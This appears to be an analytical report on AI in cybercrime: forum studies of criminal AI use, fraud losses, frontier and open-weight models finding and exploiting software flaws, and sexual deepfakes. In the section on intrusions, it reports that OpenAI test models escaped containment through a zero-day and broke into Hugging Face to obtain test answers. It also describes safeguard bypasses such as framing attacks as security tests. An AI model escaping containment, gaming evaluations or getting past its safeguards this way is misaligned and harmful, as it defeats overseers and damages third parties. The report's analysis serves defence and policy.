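More AI on the drone would also reduce the need for a satellite link. But Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a fully automated interceptor for air defence did not exist yet, though some devices already had part of the technology. Azhnyuk said there could be thousands of such systems by the end of 2026. Other Ukrainian developers were more cautious about defences that rely entirely on AI.

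## How criminals use AI for fraud and hacking services

Cybercriminals rent much of their technology. Most never learned to write malicious software, because they could buy or rent it from someone who had. Language models most obviously offer beginners skill, but beginners could already manage without it, so the models change this trade less than one might expect.

### A trade in ready-made tools

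*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest account of AI in this trade, beginning with the trade's history. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled people wrote their own tools and broke into company and government networks. Later, experienced hackers sold tools to novices, and a second market developed for help getting the tools to work. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the result, a model known as cybercrime as a service. A customer can now rent a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) or buy access to a company's systems from a group that specialises in break-ins. Website templates, scam scripts and old attack code also circulate, and sellers often give them away once they stop working well.

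Criminal businesses rarely invent technology. They have no outside investors, and rivals or the police end many experiments early, so they mostly adapt tools that legitimate companies have already made reliable. Dull work, such as running servers, dealing with customers and laundering stolen money, is usually what limits their growth.

Suppose a scam costs $1,000 a week to run, including $50 for software and $600 for staff (invented figures). A model that wrote all the software for free would cut the cost by 5%, while one that did half the staff's work would cut it by 30%. AI could therefore matter more to criminals as a source of labour than of skill.

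Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. They were the largest category of loss in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammer befriends a victim online and gradually persuades them to invest in a fake trading platform. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to do the work. The scams are a good candidate for automation because much of the work is conversation, which language models do well, though a gang that uses forced labour has less reason to replace its workers than an ordinary employer.

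### Two scenarios and 100 million posts

Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios for the largest and smallest changes they think AI might bring. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang, and somebody packages them as a product that one person can buy and run for a steady income. People would still have to repair unreliable tools and respond to the police and technology companies, but the trade would change about as much as it did when sellers moved from selling tools to selling services.

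The smaller change is "Vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. Skilled criminals become somewhat more productive, and more novices enter the trade with fragile programs they don't understand. The main ways of making money stay the same.

To find out which was happening, the researchers used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. A search for AI-related words found 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. The AI topics never had more than 100 threads a month, but that is an undercount, because the software failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards that the researchers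 knew were about AI.

They also read 3,203 threads: 300 chosen at random, 300 chosen to cover the range of topics, and 2,603 that a small language model picked out as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The threads the model picked were longer and more detailed, but reading only those would have given a misleading picture of how common AI-assisted coding was, because the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

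The model also labelled 106 threads, about 0.1% of the total, as cases in which AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier. It got these detailed labels wrong almost every time, so the count cannot be used to measure uplift for beginners. The evidence on uplift therefore rests on the researchers' own reading. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read a sample of 575 to see what had changed.

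### What forum users did with AI

Members of the forums used AI mainly for moneymaking schemes that had little to do with hacking. They filled websites with generated text, pushed the sites up Google's search rankings and collected advertising money. They also made e-books, ran social media bots and wrote messages for romance scams. These schemes earn so little per page or per victim that they already relied on automation before ChatGPT, and many still bring in only a few hundred dollars a week. They also take a surprising amount of human work. Members describe editing generated text by hand so that search engines won't lower its ranking.

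AI has also hurt some of the same schemes. More people get answers from chatbots or Google's AI summaries, so fewer visit spammers' websites. Romance scammers complain that potential victims talk to chatbots instead, and that people have become more suspicious of automated messages. Some members think a real person's attention is worth more than before. Heavy use of AI is therefore weak evidence of extra harm. If a spammer publishes twice as many pages and each earns half as much, the spammer gains nothing, although search results get worse for everyone else.

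Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. When one member posted a method for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, another criticized it, saying a security analyst would celebrate if attackers worked like that. The researchers also found almost no discussion of AI agents running botnets or laundering money.

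Members who could already program did benefit from chatbots, using them to explain error messages and write routine code, much as they had once searched the web for examples. Novices gained little because they couldn't tell which part of a faulty program to fix. The earlier example of checking costs assumed an employee who always notices a failure, but a novice may never notice one. Ready-made attack scripts, by contrast, come with some evidence that they work. Many newcomers also join a forum for company and status, which a chatbot can't provide.

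In January 2026, forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as ordinary programmers did. This suggests that better models do matter to criminals, since weaker chatbots had been available for three years without being adopted so widely. But forum members used Claude overwhelmingly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and beginners still struggled. In a typical thread after January, someone had finished a program with AI but couldn't make money from it, as one would expect if a lack of software had never held these businesses back.

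The evidence so far fits the Vibercrime scenario better. Hughes and colleagues see hints of the other scenario in large bot operations, whose members use AI to make automated accounts look human while platforms use AI to detect them.

The study has a serious gap because it covers only forums that anyone can join, which leaves out closed groups, organised crime and government hackers. Hughes and colleagues answer that criminals usually sell what works, so a real breakthrough would soon have produced guides and services on the forums. That is a good argument about mass-market tools, but a gang that earns millions from a method has a strong reason to keep it private. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had planned a mass attack with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped build. A study of public forums can miss important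 cases like this. Hughes and colleagues themselves suspect that only professional groups use cloned voices and faked video to defraud companies. Their findings are strong evidence about novices and small-time fraudsters, but much weaker evidence about the criminals who could do the most damage.

### AI on the fraud forum Dread

A second study finds a similar pattern on Dread, one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities between February 2018 and January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of a fraud, from building tools to laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions. Almost 72% of the 50,761 users had posted only in communities assigned to a single stage, which is consistent with a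 trade of specialists.

| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools and hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

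AI came up in only 0.3% of posts and comments, and 62% of those mentions were in the hacking community. The last two stages accounted for eight mentions combined. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has entered the preparatory stages but has had little effect on the operational ones.

AI was mentioned less often in the last two stages, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. Those stages had eight mentions, and would have had about 52 at the average rate for the whole sample. But the hacking community raises that average, and at the average rate of the other five stages they would have had about 24. Identity forgery also comes after the preparatory stages in this scheme, and AI came up there slightly more often than in discussions of fraud methods.

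A bigger problem is that the study counts talk about AI rather than use of it, so it is weaker evidence of where AI helps criminals steal. The execution stage consists of a single community that discusses banks' security. A romance scammer who uses a chatbot to write to victims all day would have little reason to mention it there.

Sundriyal and colleagues also suggest that monitoring the preparatory communities could give early warning, because the execution community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release and the laundering community first mentioned it after 27 months. Those dates are based on three and five mentions, respectively, so they are a poor basis for estimating how long a new technique takes to reach working fraudsters.

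### Criminal chatbots and resold accounts

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT, which would supposedly answer anything. These products got a lot of press coverage, but on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, most of the discussion was people asking for free access or speculating about the future of hacking. Reviewers often found the products useless. People who said they had developed one of them eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". It ran on GPT-J 6B, a small language model that anyone could download. On the forum Dread, ChatGPT came up 375 times, compared with 109 times for five chatbots made for crime combined.

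Other products depend on the companies whose restrictions they claim to escape. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examined Xanthorox, which its seller described as a custom, self-hosted AI for producing malware and phishing messages. Xanthorox actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Because it wasn't self-hosted, Google was able to shut down all the accounts it could link to Xanthorox. Google concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones instead.

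Criminals also use ordinary commercial products directly. In November 2025, Google found web pages that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange to steal customers' login details. The criminals probably built the pages with Lovable, a mainstream service that makes websites from written descriptions.

Developers limit how much each customer can use and ban criminals they catch, so criminals also buy and sell access. Thieves steal and resell API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. Google's May report describes groups that pool many paid accounts or open new ones automatically. The examples it names are hacking groups linked to China, so they are little evidence of how ordinary fraudsters get access. But Hughes and colleagues also found an active trade in chatbot accounts on the forums, and a growing number of sellers who take payment for Claude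 access that doesn't exist.

Much of the "cheap" AI that criminals use is therefore cut-price access to closed models, including some frontier models. This access is cheap because criminals steal it, share it or use a free allowance, and the developer can still withdraw it.

That power seems to make some difference. By late 2024, forum members were complaining that ways around the safeguards of mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues find that these safeguards help, which is more convincing because they are sharply critical of the AI industry. They argue that even a safeguard people can get around adds cost and delay, making schemes harder to run on a large scale.

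That effect depends on how much the criminal earns. Suppose each ban costs $90 in lost time and a replacement account (again an invented figure). A fraudster who makes $300 a week loses 7.5% of that income to one ban every four weeks, and 60% to two bans a week. A gang that makes $100,000 a week loses less than 0.2% even with two bans a week. Frequent bans could therefore put many small operators out of business while barely affecting the professional groups behind the largest frauds.

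Refusals are less useful than bans here because many criminal requests look innocent. Requests to translate a letter or build a login page are usually harmless, and the harmful ones are hard to identify from the wording alone. The developer has to recognise the customer as a criminal from other evidence, as Google did with Xanthorox.

Criminals who lose access to closed models can also turn to open-weight ones. Forum members complained that these were weaker, slower and demanding to run, but many of the complaints date from before 2026, and open-weight models have improved enormously since. Better models would probably do little to improve scam messages and filler text for websites. If so, criminals use closed models for these tasks mainly because they are convenient, and most of the fraud would be delayed rather than prevented if developers closed their accounts. Developers' control over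 who uses their models should matter more for difficult programming, at least until open-weight models catch up.

Nobody knows what share of criminals' AI use runs through closed models. Google sees the abuse of its own service but not what happens on private computers, so its reports would make closed models look dominant even if they weren't. The forum evidence is more helpful because members have no reason to favour one kind of model when they discuss what works, and they clearly prefer mainstream products. But it doesn't cover what criminals use in private groups.

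### Losses from AI-assisted fraud

The best available figures cover only the United States. In its report on 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.9 billion total).

AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about 71%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, at about $118,500 per complaint, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a scam more lucrative.

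The 4.3% is a poor estimate of AI's true share. PPC Land describes it as covering schemes "referencing AI", so it depends on what victims noticed and reported. A victim who received friendly messages for months may not know that a chatbot wrote them, and the FBI says the figure may be too low. It could also be too high, because some scammers claim that AI picks the trades on their fake investment platforms. A victim could mention this even if the scammers used no AI. The undercount is probably the larger error because generated text is so hard to recognise, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of its size.

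The trend in total losses doesn't show whether AI has transformed fraud either. Losses reported to the FBI grew about 2.5-fold from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. They grew about 1.7-fold from 2023 to 2025, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. The slower growth doesn't rule out a large effect from AI, because the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom probably inflated the earlier growth. AI could have added a good deal to the later losses without this being visible in the totals.

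Even a perfect count would include many frauds that would have happened without AI. The FBI attributes $17.7 billion of the 2025 losses to fraud, as opposed to crimes such as data theft. The extra loss due to AI depends on how much of that fraud involved AI and how much more the fraudsters took as a result:

| Share of fraud losses involving AI | Extra loss if AI raised takings by 10% | Extra loss if AI doubled takings |
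| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $80 million | $440 million |
| 50% | $800 million | $4.4 billion |

None of these four combinations seems absurd, yet the largest result is 55 times the smallest. The FBI's $893 million falls within that range, but mostly by coincidence, because it measures something different.

No comparable figure for 2026 seems to exist yet. The FBI published its report on 2025 in April 2026, so the next one is probably some months away. It will be the first to cover a period after criminals on the forums adopted Claude in large numbers. Records from scam centres would be more informative than another count of complaints. If police seized the message logs of a centre that had started using chatbots, investigators could compare how much each worker brought in before and after the change.

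## Finding and exploiting software flaws with the newest models

A very capable model is much more useful for breaking into a modern web browser than for running a romance scam. Browsers are among the most heavily tested programs, and few people can find a serious flaw in one. Even fewer can write an exploit, a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw. Attackers need both skills, while defenders mostly need the first, because they can fix a flaw without exploiting it.

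### Firefox and Project Glasswing

In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to search Firefox's code. The model found a serious memory flaw after 20 minutes and 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into exploits. Only two worked, and only against a test version of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage, but that it was unlikely to last very long.

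Mozilla then built its own search system. Its earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the new system lets a model write and run tests for suspected flaws and discard those it can't reproduce. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

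| How Mozilla learned of the bugs it fixed in April 2026 | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Other techniques, such as automated testing with random inputs | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview found almost three-quarters of the total, but the other models alone found more flaws than Mozilla used to fix in a month from all sources. Nobody seems to have run Opus 4.6 over the same code with the same effort, so it is hard to tell how many of the 271 needed the stronger model. Mozilla credits the jump to both its own improved methods and better models.

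Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity. One such flaw is rarely enough to take over a computer, because an attacker usually has to combine several to get through layers of protection. Mozilla's logs show that the models tried many times to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed, and failed each time. Fixing the bugs took much more work than finding them, and more than 100 people contributed code.

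Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model. According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers caught up. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some security experts were unconvinced. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt, and traces the dispute to disagreement over whether older models could already do much the same.

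### How much Mythos Preview added

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different answers for the two skills.

Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The similar scores that some sceptics cited for the two models came from an early version of Mythos Preview or from tests that were too easy to separate them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a jump mainly in simulated attacks with many steps.

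The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That looks like a large effect, but Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. (Recognising a flaw is easier when the tester already knows that one is there.)

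The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This is some evidence that older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities, but it may also mean that curl had few left to find.

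Epoch AI suspects that the practical gain came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgements of which flaws mattered. But people still had a lot to check. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used Mythos Preview and two other frontier models, found that about 30% of the reported flaws weren't real, although the rate fell as it adapted the models to its own products (Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026)).

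If Epoch AI is right, the strongest model's biggest advantage was in exploiting flaws, which attackers need to do and most defenders don't. That is a good reason to have restricted the model, even if Opus 4.6 could have found most of the same flaws.

### GLM-5.3 and its safeguards

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on practice tasks to find vulnerabilities. The company presented this as a benefit to defenders and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the training also made the model much better at exploiting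 flaws, which Z.ai hadn't intended.

Z.ai's own tests put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models on one benchmark and well behind on another:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Not given | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 78.0% |

On CyberGym, a model gets a description of an old flaw and has to crash the affected program. Epoch AI thinks the test is essentially too easy for the best models, so a tie on it means little. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, which can be misleading. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July without completing the final stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models completed it for 20 on average.

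GLM-5.3 came much closer to the older Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But the most advanced models had improved by then. In September the blogger jyn listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100% on ExploitBench.

The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to test its safeguards, but the safeguards seem to have been weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI had found something similar with the previous model, GLM-5.2. It refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught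 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Stronger safeguards would have helped mainly on Z.ai's own service, since the company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model after it released the weights. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs a powerful server, but Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. jyn estimates that Flash runs on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware and guesses, without having hacking scores for it, that it hacks about as well as the full model or slightly worse.

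### Attacks built from published fixes

A security fix also helps attackers find the flaw it corrects. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive the update that contains it. This interval is known as the patch gap. It used to be hard to exploit because working backwards from a fix took time and rare expertise.

Anthropic reported in June that its frontier model Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The model also built 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and each of those exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models could build some exploits too, but fewer, and only with their safeguards off.

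By October an open-weight model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that Epoch AI ran with GLM-5.3. The researchers gave the model a current version of Firefox, basic tools and the information public on the day that version was released. They wanted it to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they told the model to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users and gave it no further help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so GLM-5.3 also had to work out which changes concerned security.

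GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Eight months earlier, Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits for $4,000, but they worked only with the sandbox removed. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting GLM-5.3 blocked the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise.

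The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of this work but would probably waste money on failed approaches. Epoch AI spent around another $100,000 trying and failing to break into Chrome the same way.

The method may also be less reliable than its perfect record against Firefox suggests. All the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. The flaw is still worrying for defenders because, unless it was new, Mozilla had missed it during months of searching with stronger models.

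Cheaper exploits make slow updates more dangerous in two ways. First, attackers can have a working exploit sooner, and users are exposed from then until they install the update. The table shows the length of that exposure for three delays between a fix becoming public and a user installing it. The 30-day figure is a hypothetical time for skilled human work, while the other two times come from Epoch AI's experiment.

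| Time needed to build the exploit | Exposure if the update arrives after 3 days | After 7 days | After 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | None | None | 30 days |
| 2 days | 1 day | 5 days | 58 days |
| 12 hours | 2.5 days | 6.5 days | 59.5 days |

Weekly updates are fast enough when an exploit takes a month to develop, but if it takes two days, they leave users exposed for five days out of seven. Releasing the update four days sooner removes 80% of that exposure. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues warn that this might not be fast enough.

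The second is price. If an attacker makes $10 from each victim, an exploit that costs $1,000 breaks even after 100 victims, while one that costs $100,000 in experts' time needs 10,000. Some flaws that only spies or large gangs once found worth exploiting will therefore become worthwhile for smaller groups. Firefox has about 200 million users, so attackers could profit even if users are exposed only briefly.

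Organisations that can't update quickly are in the worst position. jyn argues that deploying fixes is now the hard part of security, because critical systems may need an in-person visit or a carefully staged rollout. Fixing Linux doesn't help a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

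This complicates the case for Project Glasswing. When a frontier model finds thousands of flaws, it leads to thousands of fixes, and each public fix can help someone with a cheaper model attack people who haven't installed it. The search still makes people who update quickly safer, since the flaws were already there, but it could make things worse for those who update slowly or never.

### Intrusions so far

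The first well-known case involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had uncovered the first documented fully automated cyberattack, by suspected Chinese state hackers using Claude (Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025)). The model's identity isn't in doubt, because the hackers used Anthropic's own service. "Fully automated" was an exaggeration, though, since researchers noted that the campaign still needed significant human work.

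The zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 is harder to classify. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists.) It let an attacker who had a valid password get around two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that the criminals used AI, mainly because of the style of their code. The code had textbook formatting, an unusual number of explanatory notes, and a made-up severity score.

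Those clues suggest the criminals used a language model but don't indicate which one. Google doesn't think it was Gemini. It points out that frontier models are good at finding this kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, but that doesn't show the criminals used one. Google told the vendor about the flaw and may have stopped the planned mass attack, so this zero-day may have done no damage.

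The same report describes a clearer case of attackers using cheap AI. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of what is on the screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and follows the instructions it returns. The model's name appears in the program, so there is little doubt about which model it uses. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap closed model that was far behind the frontier by 2026. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, much as it had shut down Xanthorox's accounts.

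In July an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the model was unknown. Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their refusals reduced. Without being told to by anyone, they exploited a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the test answers. They took credentials and accessed some internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or software it distributes.

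Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in its response, and supporters of open models have cited this as a success for defence. GLM-5.2 helped investigate the attack but didn't stop it. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model that the company doesn't name, raised the alarm. Investigators then had to reconstruct what the attackers had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. GLM-5.2 did the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and running it on Hugging Face's own machines kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

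The blocked models could probably have done the analysis, so the episode shows the value of having a model that nobody else can restrict, rather than a more capable one. OpenAI has since accepted Hugging Face into its programme for trusted defenders, which may prevent the same problem with OpenAI's models.

On 12 August the Israeli security company Dream described an automated attack on Taiwan's government. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the system mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over about four days in early July. Dream found about 1,400 files that the attackers had used. Experts suspect the attackers were based in China, but nobody has confirmed this.

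Dream's report doesn't identify the model used in this attack, according to TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan*, though many reports called it an attack by open-source AI. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the hackers used open-source models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which give a model tools and coordinate its work. The model can be open or closed. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test, which could work on either kind.

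The report also includes no confirmation from the victim, and it says in one place that the attackers installed hidden access but in another that a login check blocked it. Dream also says the system needed careful human tuning. The theft of the records is plausible, but this case can't count as evidence for open-weight models until someone identifies the model.

Hackers are interested in open-weight models. In June, Axios reported that members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. But as of 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to that model. Blanco cites this observation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models.

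### How much of the damage needed a frontier model

The Hugging Face intrusion probably required one of the newest models. In the same month, Kimi K3 failed to complete a single exploit on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated network. An open-weight model might have managed parts of the attack, but probably not all of it. Yet no criminal was involved. The harm came from a developer testing its own models without adequate containment, so restricting who could buy GPT-5.6 Sol would not have prevented it.

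The attack on Taiwan probably didn't need a frontier model. It relied on cracked passwords and weak login checks, which hackers were exploiting long before language models existed. AI seems to have contributed speed and labour, since up to eight agents worked at once. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 may have needed one of the best models of that time, but open-weight models have since passed that level. There is too little evidence to say whether the zero-day that Google found required a frontier model.

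The known damage from AI-assisted break-ins is small so far, and most of it came from attacks that either didn't need a frontier model or needed one that is no longer at the frontier. This is weaker evidence than it seems that cheap models determine AI's impact. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview away from most people who might have misused it, and that restriction may explain its lack of victims. Defenders also used frontier models to fix thousands of flaws, and nobody can count the attacks this prevented.

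As with fraud, the public record misses much of what criminals do with open-weight models on their own machines, and investigators rarely learn which model wrote a piece of code. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* presents this privacy as the main reason to worry about open-weight models. Criminals could direct teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in with no company watching. Nothing public shows that this has happened on a large scale. But five or six weeks without a known attack is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is harmless, because criminals need time to build tools around a new model and victims often take months to discover a break-in.

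## Sexual deepfakes from adapted open models and from mainstream apps

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without their consent. Making one has never required the best model available, the harm is already widespread, and several groups have tried to count it. That makes sexual deepfakes a clearer test case than hacking, where investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. The open question is which kind of cheap AI causes most of the harm. The main candidates are image models that people download and adapt, and apps and chatbots that take no skill to use.

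### Adapted image models

Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, first came out in 2022. A general image model can't reliably depict a private person because it hasn't learned what they look like. People get around this by fine-tuning the model on photographs of that person. The usual method produces a small, easily shared add-on file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Some newer models don't need fine-tuning because they can alter or animate a single photograph.

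Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of about 2,000 models of real people that the researchers examined more closely on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. These figures count models and downloads, not sexual images, and a person who downloads a model may make thousands of pictures with it or none. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", though Civitai's rules gave them a reason to avoid such labels.

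Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a better open-weight model called Flux came out. Capability therefore matters to the people who make these images, but the improvement that helped them was in models they could download.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026, about a third of them videos. Detection software attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family, which dates from 2022, more than to any other model family. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. The software can be wrong, and the figures leave out photographs in which AI changed only the clothing.

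Cui and colleagues classified 55.8% of these images and videos as showing people who weren't celebrities. Earlier research put the share at 4.7%, but it covered MrDeepfakes, a site that only allowed celebrities, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the change. Private people are still clearly common targets. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on the same board and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. The posts often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

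The requests also show that free models don't enable everyone to make deepfakes. Many people on the board post a photograph and wait for one of a small group of skilled members to make the deepfake for them. The most prolific of these members made 780 of the images and videos in the sample.

### Apps, schools and child abuse material

"Nudification" apps sell the same result to people with no skill. The customer uploads a photograph and pays, and the app returns a fake nude. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found links on Reddit to 54 such commercial products in the second half of 2025. It also cites investigations that found more than 100 in Apple's and Google's app stores.

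Customers rarely know which model an app uses. It may well be open-weight, since companies can adapt and host these models too. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 downloadable image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. Two companies offered 3,930 of these models as online services, so people can use openly released models without downloading them.

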